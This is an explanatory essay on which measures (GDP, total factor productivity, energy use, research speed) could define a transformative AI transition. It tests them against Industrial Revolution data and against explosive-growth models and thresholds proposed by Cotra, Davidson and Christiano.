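# Which measure of change should define a transformative AI transition?

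## What does "transformative" mean, and what must a measure of it do?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or the steam-driven factory did. Funders and researchers concerned with the risks of AI began using the term in the second half of the 2010s, and economists have since adopted it. It defines AI by its effects on the world, whereas the better-known term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Applying the term "transformative" therefore requires a way to measure those effects, and there is no agreed measure. The usual candidates are economic output, productivity, energy use and the speed of research. These can lead to different conclusions, since research may speed up enough to suggest that the transition has begun while output grows no faster than usual.

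### Karnofsky's definition and its heirs

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Later writers keep returning to this definition. Karnofsky chose those two events because he thought both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation and had grown largely out of new technologies and ideas. Because two such transitions had occurred in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he thought it was a mistake to dismiss a third as impossible. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

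Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. The third way is for surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI to drive the transition itself.

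The clauses about science and weapons both refer back to a transition on the scale of the two revolutions, which is what needs measuring. Only the clause about jobs and wages avoids this, and it concerns what AI *can* do. Karnofsky accepted that neither the short definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. Tying the jobs clause to the jobs of 2016 was sensible. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda for economists, that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, so "the share of human work that machines can do" has no fixed meaning without a base year.

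Most readers still underestimated the change that the definition described. They kept confusing it with the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually stands for a much smaller change, so Open Philanthropy later published a short note to clarify. To show the scale it had in mind, the foundation charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

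The note also distinguishes between when a change becomes inevitable and when it arrives. Open Philanthropy suggested that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution may already have been bound to remake the world, even though most of its effects still lay ahead. AI might similarly "lock in" a transition years before the transition is visible in any statistic.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared Karnofsky's definition with three others and found all four ambiguous. Dafoe (2018) referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. Horowitz (2018) placed transformative AI somewhere between a narrow task and superintelligence, which is a very wide range. Like Karnofsky, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used the Industrial Revolution as their comparison without saying what would make a change comparable.

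Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own proposal starts from practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo once it has happened, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They then grade such change by how broad and how extreme it is:

- "Narrowly transformative" AI alters one domain for good, as nuclear weapons altered war.
- "Transformative" AI reaches most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
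- "Radically transformative" AI goes further and either shifts the metrics of human progress and well-being radically or reverses trends that people had thought permanent.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI corresponds to their radical grade. An AI as important as electricity would not meet that definition, which is probably not what most people expect when they hear "transformative".

The scheme makes the use of "transformative" much less vague, but its definition refers to "the metrics" without choosing among them. The two authors plot world GDP and war-making capacity, and also mention health, economic well-being and energy capture (all the energy a society takes from its environment). A change could be radical on one of these metrics and slight on another. The authors also grade AI by its *potential*, so a system could earn the top grade before anything in the world had changed.

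### Output, productivity and doubling times

Most attempts to quantify "comparable" begin with gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses bread as an example. A loaf that a baker sells counts towards GDP. The flour in it is not counted separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it, and a loaf that the baker makes for his own family is not counted at all. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP.

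Statisticians first collect these sums as nominal values, meaning at current prices. If spending rises by 5% in a year while prices rise by 2%, the quantity of goods and services has grown by about 3%. Economists call this real growth, and the price index they use to convert nominal values into real ones is the deflator.

Real output can grow because people work more, because firms install more machines, or because the same people and machines produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the last of these. RAND, an American research institute, describes it as the part of labour productivity that remains after accounting for improvements in the workforce and growth in capital per worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives figures for American private business outside farming. In 2025 capital input grew by 2.7% and labour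 input by 1.1%, which combine to 1.7%, while output grew by 2.6%. Dividing the output index by the combined input index gives TFP growth of 0.8%, after rounding. Output per hour worked, the more familiar figure, rose by 2.2% that year, but more than half of that came from extra capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

Economists define "transformative" AI sometimes by its effects and sometimes by its abilities. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses an effect. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, it requires total factor productivity (TFP) to grow at least three to five times faster than its historical average. But when the same three economists convened a conference on the subject that September, they asked contributors to assume a technology. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal,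 Brynjolfsson and Korinek) describes it as millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds and work 10 to 100 times faster. Whether such systems would triple TFP growth is an open question that the conference was partly meant to address.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. Output that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Size after ten years |
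|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

The 3% row represents the historical growth rate. The world economy has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and the IMF expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Davidson calls growth of 30% a year "explosive". One year at that rate would expand the economy as much as about nine years at 3%.

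A growth-rate threshold adds a condition about speed. Karnofsky's definition specifies how large a transition must be, but not how fast. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues restated his definition in their draft agenda, they added that the change would take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. That may well prove true of AI, but it is a separate claim. A transition as large and as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would meet Karnofsky's definition without growth ever coming near 30%.

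### From chips to welfare

AI development affects people's lives through several steps, and each candidate measure belongs to one of them. Developers buy inputs (chips, electricity and researchers' time) and use them to build AI capabilities. Firms, laboratories and households then adopt the systems, some quickly and some hardly at all. Adoption changes how much the economy produces and how fast new ideas arrive. The last step is welfare, which depends on output and many other things.

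| Step | What happens there | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Developers buy chips and power and hire researchers | Computing power, AI's electricity use, spending |
| Capabilities | AI systems become able to do more tasks | Benchmark scores, share of tasks AI can do |
| Adoption | Firms, laboratories and households put AI to work | Share of firms or of tasks with AI |
| Research | AI helps to find new ideas | Research productivity, research speed-up |
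| Output | The economy makes more, or makes it with less | GDP, gross world product, TFP, total energy use |
| Welfare | People live better or worse lives | Health, well-being, distribution of income and power |

Energy appears twice because the electricity that data centres draw is an input, while energy capture reflects everything a society does and so belongs near output. The research row is also awkward, because AI research feeds back into capabilities and makes part of the chain a loop. Research productivity is the growth of ideas or technology divided by the effort that goes into it. A research speed-up is how many times faster a field advances with AI than it would without it.

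*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the middle of this chain. Its model calculates GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, the gain on each task, and how far AI replaces workers or assists them. In the modest scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher and growing at 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

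Korinek and colleagues describe the effects of the extreme scenario as transformative, though growth reaches only half of Davidson's 30%, partly because their model treats tasks as complements. If AI reviews contracts at almost no cost but the rest of the work takes as long as before, those slower tasks, which economists call bottlenecks, limit total output. Research also adds little in the model, raising labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario. The economists acknowledge that this figure is likely too low, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

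Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so the small effects seen in economic data to date fit the modest path and the start of the extreme path equally well.

The later links may be slow to show that the economy has changed. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that official statistics reveal a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians must first update their classifications, their surveys and sometimes their concepts. They compare this to the early factories, when tables of what industries bought and sold, had anyone kept them, would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the new way of organising work. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that.

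Measures from earlier in the chain change sooner but are less informative. Coyle and Poquiz consider growth in national electricity output a useful sign of AI use because it is easy to measure, but it doesn't indicate what AI achieves with that electricity. Adoption surveys are also limited because they typically record whether a firm uses AI, but not how much. In two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI.

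### Three jobs, five tests

People want a measure of transformation to define the transition, settle a forecast, or trigger a policy. A definition can be slow to apply and still be meaningful, even if historians need until 2080 to agree that a transition took place.

A forecast needs a published figure, a date, and a rule clear enough that two people who bet against each other would agree on who won. The choice of figure can decide the bet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists predicted that AI would far surpass the systems of the day by 2030, but most expected US GDP, TFP and labour-force participation to stay close to their historical trends.

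A policy trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that puts a policy into force when some indicator crosses a threshold. It has to fire while action can still help. Open Philanthropy's remark about 1810 is most relevant here, because a trigger that waited for the effects of the Industrial Revolution to show would have fired long after anyone could have altered its course.

Five questions help judge whether a measure suits a given purpose. Does it track what matters? How soon does it change? Can anyone attribute that change to AI? Can interested parties game it? Does it have a natural threshold?

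GDP has well-known gaps on the first count. Callen notes that it misses unpaid work, lost leisure, environmental damage and the distribution of income. It can also miss shifts in power. For example, Karnofsky's transition might come about through AI surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent, which need not raise output.

Most productivity figures are slow to show a change. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. Current data are no clearer, because output per hour has made solid gains in recent years while the bank's index of total factor productivity has grown modestly.

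Economic changes are hard to attribute to AI because economies also change sharply for other reasons. Hours worked in American business grew by 5.5% in 2021 as the country reopened after the pandemic, and AI did not cause that growth. A data centre's electricity bill is much easier to attribute to AI.

Gaming matters most where money or regulation depends on the measure. A developer that faces new duties once its model passes a certain score has a reason to keep the score just below that threshold. Indicators can also mislead when no one is trying to avoid a rule. Coyle and Poquiz mention job advertisements that demand several programming languages for work that is mainly spreadsheets, so counting advertisements can overcount AI workers. GDP is harder to manipulate, if only because statistical agencies compile it from so many sources.

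There may be no natural threshold for transformative change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a sharp boundary, and would rather watch a group of them. Thirty per cent growth is a round number, ten times the rate the world is used to. Karnofsky's "more than half of world wages" is a little less arbitrary, because a majority is a meaningful dividing line. Perhaps the best candidate is a lasting break in a trend. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who described the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition after which "the old parameters no longer hold". But nobody can distinguish a lasting break from a few good years until those years have passed.

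## Which measures would have shown the Industrial Revolution as it happened?

The Industrial Revolution is the natural test case for a measure of transformation, because Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with it and historians know how it turned out. They usually date it in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, when mechanical spinning, new ways of refining iron and James Watt's steam engine came into use. A measure meant to define such a transition should show this one, and if it is also meant to give warning, it should have moved by about 1800. Few of the usual measures had moved by then.

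### Six curves over three thousand years

Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, tried to measure the whole change, starting from 1000 BCE. The project grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy. He listed what he thought mattered most in human life, then looked for a measure of each item with estimates reaching back to antiquity. For two items, how people feel about their lives and how well they get on with one another, he found nothing usable. Six measures remained:

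| Measure | Why he chose it | Basis of the early figures | When it bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Sums up hunger, disease, violence and medical care | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years | Early 1800s in the first industrial countries, later elsewhere |
| GDP per person | Reflects people's command over goods | Inference from population growth | After 1800 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Extra money matters most to the poor | A nearly flat line before 1820 | From 1820, when the estimates begin |
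| Energy capture per person | Almost any goal takes energy | Archaeology and comparison, for leading regions only | Just after 1800 |
| War-making capacity | Stands in for technology | One historian's judgement, for leading regions only | 1800s, with most of the rise after 1900 |
| Share of people living in democracies | Stands in for political freedom | Zero before 1800, when the dataset begins | Around 1830 or later |

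Muehlhauser includes war-making in a list about well-being. He reasons that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin. Records of war are also unusually good, whereas figures for patents or research spending cover only recent times.

Global life expectancy probably varied by no more than about five years before industrialization. By 2000, it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

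The timing is less certain. Muehlhauser puts most of the bends between 1800 and 1880, and suggests that industry took time to spread beyond Western Europe and then more time to improve people's lives. He was impressed that the curves all turn upwards together, when they could easily have moved independently. But three of the six are flat in the early centuries because he filled gaps in the data with flat lines. His guesses are sensible (every source he consulted put ancient and medieval life expectancy below 45), but they can't reveal an earlier bend. The chart also covers 3,000 years, so 80 years take up less than 3% of it, and measures that bend 80 years apart will seem to bend at the same time.

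The figures for GDP per person before 1820 are inferred from population, though they look more like real data because they at least rise and fall before 1800. Muehlhauser took them from the economist Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). For the years from 1820, De Long relied on Angus Maddison's estimates of world income. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 international dollars. De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier times, so that slow population growth implied low income. This follows Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it has used up any gain in output.

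De Long then corrected for new goods. He reckoned that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth since then by four. He published the figures with and without this adjustment:

| Year | GDP per person, adjusted for new goods | Annual growth since the previous date | GDP per person, unadjusted | Annual growth since the previous date |
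|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | $178 | – | $662 | – |
| 1800 | $195 | 0.2% | $722 | 0.2% |
| 1850 | $300 | 0.9% | $788 | 0.2% |
| 1900 | $679 | 1.6% | $1,263 | 0.9% |
| 2000 | $6,539 | 2.3% | $6,103 | 1.6% |

The adjusted figures, which Muehlhauser charts, start growing faster just after 1800. The unadjusted figures grow no faster from 1800 to 1850 than in the half-century before, and speed up only after 1850. So the best-known chart of world income bends at 1800 because De Long started his correction in that year. He has a good argument for some correction. He writes that he would be very unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on goods that existed before 1800. This supports a large adjustment over two centuries, but doesn't establish how much of it belongs in the first fifty years.

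Critics also dispute the figures for the years before 1800. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long says that, lacking data, economists can "make data up out of thin air" from population growth. As a check, he notes that pre-industrial skeletons are short, as one would expect of badly fed people. An ancient historian replies in *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* that quite a bit of historical evidence goes against De Long's assumptions.

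### Energy and war

Muehlhauser's figures for energy and war come from Ian Morris, a historian who wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world. In *Social Development* (2010), Morris scores societies on four traits: energy capture, organisation (measured by city size), war-making and information technology. On each trait, the leading society in 2000 gets 250 points and every other society gets points in proportion. Americans in 2000 captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so the energy score is 250 × kilocalories ÷ 230,000. Britain, the leading Western region in 1800, captured about 38,000 and scores 41.

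Morris counts food, fuel and raw materials. He began with rough 1971 estimates by the geoscientist Earl Cook for typical foragers, farmers and industrial workers, then adjusted them for particular places and dates. He worked backwards from the best-documented years. He combined fuel statistics with population figures for 1800 and 1900, but for antiquity he had to rely on excavated crops and houses, comparisons with better-known peasant societies, and traces of pollution in ice cores.

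Morris estimates that Roman energy capture was 31,000 kilocalories in the first century CE. It fell to 25,000 in the early Middle Ages and was back at 32,000 by 1700. In 1800 it was still only about a fifth above the Roman peak, and errors in the two estimates could account for most of that gap. By 1900 it had reached 92,000. Morris believes that farming societies had pressed against a ceiling for nearly 2,000 years, until British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

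What a measure shows also depends on the area it covers. In *Power to the People*, Kander, Malanima and Warde (2013) find that energy use per person in Europe as a whole hardly changed between 1500 and 1800 and fell slightly in the eighteenth century, though they call the trend before 1800 a rough estimate. It then grew very rapidly until about 1970. The European average in 1800 would not have shown what was happening in Britain.

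War-making is much harder to score. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Morris starts from the number of fighters a society can field and allows for the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their defences and their supplies. He used war games as a starting point for turning these factors into numbers. He judged Western forces in 1900 to be ten times as powerful as those of 1800, and those of 2000 to be 50 times as powerful as those of 1900. He calls the second figure "no more than a guesstimate" and thought 100 times just as plausible. His scores are 0.18 for 1600, 0.35 for 1700, 0.5 for 1800, 5 for 1900 and 250 for 2000.

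On a linear chart, Western war-making capacity looks flat before 1900. But it nearly doubled in the seventeenth century and grew by some 40% in the eighteenth, so someone who used it to measure progress would have concluded in 1800 that progress was slowing.

### Britain from 1760 to 1830

World averages can obscure a change that began in one country, but the British figures don't show a much sharper change. By Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's 1992 estimates, British output grew by 1.0% a year from 1760 to 1801 and by 1.9% a year from 1801 to 1831, while TFP growth rose from 0.1% to 0.35% a year. Economic historians once thought the acceleration was greater. In 1981, Charles Feinstein estimated that TFP grew by 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1830. *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2000) explains why the later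 estimates were lower. The older output series had used an unsuitable price index as its deflator, and an older index of industrial production had given far too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry.

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the exercise with newer data and shorter periods:

| Period | Output growth per year | Growth of output per hour worked | TFP growth |
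|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85% | −0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 1.11% | 0.46% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 2.06% | 1.34% |

Crafts calculates the TFP column by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, from output growth. For 1780–1800, output grew by 1.48% a year, capital by 1.50% with a weight of 0.4, and hours worked by 1.02% with a weight of 0.6, so TFP growth is 1.48 − 0.60 − 0.61 = 0.27% a year.

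These numbers are small for the event that defines "transformative". Output in the classic decades grew at about half the 3% a year that is now ordinary for the world economy. TFP in American private business grew by 0.8% in 2025, faster than Britain's in any of these periods before 1856. Britain was also slow to reach the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed, which is TFP growth of three to five times its historical average. With 1700–1760 as the baseline, Britain passed the lower end of that range only after 1830 and the upper end only after 1856.

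Part of the explanation is that the new techniques were used in only a small part of the economy. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, notes that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851. Steam also spread slowly. British steam engines totalled only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and before 1800 they added about 0.01% a year to the growth of labour productivity. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable in few places. Steam's largest contribution, 0.41% a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent of 1769.

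People burned coal for heat long before they used it to drive machines. Kander and colleagues point out that wood, fodder and food all compete for land, and coal freed Britain from that limit before steam reduced its dependence on muscle. Morris estimates that fossil fuel supplied about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories that each person in the leading Western economies captured per day in 1800, and 41,000 of 92,000 in 1900. Britain relied on coal more heavily than its neighbours did. Coal consumption would therefore have shown the change well before the number of engines did, and the number of engines would have shown it well before TFP.

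People began moving out of farming even earlier. Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, reports that Britain was already considerably more industrialised in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier work had assumed. Antràs and Voth summarise the view that followed from Crafts and Harley's figures, which is that the movement of labour from agriculture to industry was revolutionary, but the speed and source of growth were not unusual. On that view, the change most worth measuring was under way before the conventional starting date of 1760, while productivity took off about a century later.

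### What an observer in 1800 could have known

Nobody compiled GDP in 1800, and Britain held its first census only in 1801, so every growth rate for the period is a modern reconstruction. Suppose a Londoner had the modern figures up to 1800. By Crafts's 2020 estimates, output per worker had risen by about 14% since 1770, with roughly 70% of the gain coming in the 1790s. By 1820 it had hardly changed further, and the Londoner might reasonably have decided that the burst of growth was over.

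Prices and wages were easier to obtain, and Antràs and Voth use them to estimate TFP in another way. If an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income, so TFP growth should equal the growth of real wages, profit rates and land rents, weighted by their shares of income. In Crafts's version for 1770–1800, wages grew by 0.14% a year, the profit rate grew by 1.50% and rents fell by 0.19%. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, TFP growth comes to 0.35% a year. Antràs and Voth's own result for the same years is close to zero. So a contemporary who had thought of this method and collected good price records would have found little or no TFP growth.

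Data on single trades were more informative than national averages. Machine spinning made yarn cheap and weavers scarce, and a handloom weaver's weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 the wage was back at 75 pence. The real earnings of British workers as a whole rose by only about 14% over the same sixty years.

Inventions would also have been an early sign if people at the time could have identified the important ones. Crafts cites a study that ranks British patents from 1702 to 1841 by something like a citation count. Half of the highest-ranked patents had been granted by 1794, but half of all patents came after 1823. A simple count would therefore have dated the change to the 1820s. The ranking dates it to the eighteenth century, but relies on what later generations thought important.

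The clearest signal in the national figures was probably population growth combined with wages. British population growth rose from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Models of the older economy suggest that it could sustain population growth of a little under 0.5% a year before wages began to fall. Crafts calculates that the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820 if the earlier pattern had held. Wages rose by 12% instead. Malthus published his theory in 1798, just as it was ceasing to hold for Britain, which suggests that the signal was hard to read at the time even for the person who best understood the mechanism.

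Some people noticed the changes as they happened, though they had no index to measure them. O'Brien's *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* reports that European visitors admired the dynamism of British manufacturing and worried about what the growth of the towns would do to society and politics.

### How much one case can prove

These estimates are fragile. Feinstein admitted that he could estimate investment only by "conjecture and speculation". Hans-Joachim Voth's figures for working hours, which rise steeply between 1760 and 1800, would make the growth of output per hour negative in those years. Antràs and Voth also report several challenges to the low estimates. R. V. Jackson found a break in the growth of industrial output as early as the 1780s. Peter Temin argued that if only cotton and iron had become more productive, Britain should have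 imported most other manufactures, yet it went on exporting them. Crafts and Harley answered that a more flexible trade model can reconcile those exports with slow growth. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson distrust the national totals altogether and prefer to study regional specialisation, the organisation of work, and the labour of women and children. The finding of slow growth has held up fairly well, since later work with different sources keeps reproducing it. But revisions have cut estimated TFP growth for the early nineteenth century from 1.3% to about 0.2%, so a forecast judged by the original figure would have been judged wrongly.

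The causes are also disputed. Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution produced the bends in his curves, but considers this assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. The disagreement about the role of energy matters for measurement. Kander and colleagues think the great energy innovations were necessary for the modern world. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1974 that an economy can progress without natural resources, and those who agree with him point out that energy accounts for less than a tenth of modern incomes. Kander and colleagues reply that energy matters so much because it became cheap enough to support everything else. If Solow is right, an equally large transition could happen with no jump in energy use, and coal was a good indicator only because of how Britain happened to industrialise.

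O'Brien complains that generations of scholars turned the history of one well-endowed island into a model for every country, although other Western countries caught up quickly and in their own ways. A measure that fits Britain may therefore not fit countries without its advantages, such as plentiful coal.

Karnofsky's definition also names the agricultural revolution, which Muehlhauser largely leaves out because the data are so poor. The available evidence looks quite different from that for the Industrial Revolution. Morris estimates that energy capture in the leading Western region rose from 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BCE to 12,000 in 3000 BCE. De Long estimates that world population grew from 4 million to 14 million over the same period while income per person stayed near $100, though his method more or less guarantees that result. Skeletons provide independent evidence,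 and they suggest that health declined. According to De Long's 2014 reprint, adult men averaged about 69 inches before farming and about 63 inches in the farming societies that followed. A measure of income would have missed this transition, and a measure of health would have recorded a decline.

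## How much faster would output have to grow?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra turned her colleague Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution into a growth rate, in a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2–3% a year. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster again, at 20–30% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the standard definition, although he criticises its use of GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

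Cotra set her threshold on the growth rate. A threshold on the total amount of growth would have given odd results, since the post-war boom would already have counted as a second Industrial Revolution. By De Long's estimates, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, which is more than it grew in the eighty years from 1760.

### Why output became the standard

One practical advantage of output is that economists have rough estimates of it going back to 10,000 BCE, and few other measures go back nearly as far. Output also combines everything that people buy and sell into one number. As Davidson explains, world output doubles if people make twice as many things, or if they make the same number of things and each is worth twice as much. A threshold based on output therefore doesn't require anyone to guess which technologies will matter. Growth could rise tenfold without any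 progress in fundamental physics, as long as other fields made up for it.

A growth rate also allows a direct comparison with ordinary economic forecasts, which was one reason for Davidson's report. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those grounds would also be evidence against Cotra's forecast of about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

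Cotra's definition, however, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Suppose a company builds a system that can do most office work, but governments forbid its use, or firms take twenty years to reorganise around it. The system would still qualify, even if world growth stayed at 3%. The definition therefore dates the transition from the technology, which is useful because that may be close to when the change becomes inevitable. But statistical offices can't measure growth in a hypothetical world where everyone has already adopted the software. Someone has to model it, and two people with different models may never agree on whether the threshold has been passed. It is also unclear what "profitable" means, since prices and wages would be very different once everyone used the system.

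The proviso also makes it hard to judge how accurate Cotra's forecast is. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those dates are for AGI, which is arguably a less demanding standard than software that could raise world growth tenfold. The forecast could therefore be too late for AGI but about right for software that meets the growth standard.

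Davidson's threshold of 30% a year refers to growth that actually happens. He calculates that at that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set a slightly stricter rule, requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They also measure output using the figures that statistical agencies publish, which makes their version much easier to bet on than Cotra's.

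Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for the related question of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones. By his criterion, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

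| Test | What has to happen | Growth per year | Can statistics settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World growth would rise tenfold if people used the software wherever it paid | 20–30% | No |
| Davidson | World output grows this fast | 30% | Yes |
| Christiano | Output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | About 19% for four years, before any year of 100% | Yes, once one of the doublings is complete |

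Christiano's test concerns the order of events. An economy whose growth rose to 30% a year and stayed there would count as a slow takeoff, though it would pass Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might improve gradually for years while it makes up a tiny part of the economy, and have no major effect on output until it is close to the transformative level. The takeoff could then count as fast under Christiano's test even though the technology had developed slowly.

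### How machines could speed up growth

Growth of 30% a year sounds absurd for an economy that depends on human workers. Davidson illustrates why with laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the people who would benefit most, would raise world output, but by the tenth billion, another laptop would improve hardly anyone's work. If machines could also do the users' work, people could add workers along with equipment, and the shortage of users would no longer limit output.

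Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how fast such an economy could grow even if nobody invented anything new. People save a share of their output and spend it on ordinary capital and on artificial workers. These produce more output, which pays for more capital and more artificial workers. With rough figures for the American economy, growth passes 30% a year if an artificial worker costs less than

*s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

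where *s* is the share of output that people save. At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

Their estimate of the actual cost, at 2023 hardware prices, is also about $15,000, so the model only just reaches 30%. The estimate assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a human brain, which they take to be 10^15 operations a second, but that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 10^16 operations a second, each worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a factor of ten in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

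New ideas strengthen the effect because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its factories and its workers, it should be able to double its output simply by doing everything twice. Any improvement in technology comes on top of that. Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two equations:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

growth rate of *A* ∝ *I*^λ ÷ *A*^φ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is all the inputs people can build (including artificial workers), and *I* is investment in research. The exponent β measures how much output rises with those inputs, and equals 1 if doubling them doubles output. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

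Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy, which means that doubling research effort supports a level of technology roughly 25% higher. People can now build machines but not workers, so β is about a third, and the sum of λ/φ and β is well below 1. With artificial workers, β could be close to 1, and any value above 0.68 would bring the sum above 1.

When the sum exceeds 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 20, 16, 12.8 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into 100 years. No real economy can do this, so in practice the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

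In the growth models that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed in 2020, outcomes ranged from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time, depending on how far machines replace people in production and research. In an early model by Robin Hanson (2001), which Erdil and Besiroglu also describe, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

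### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

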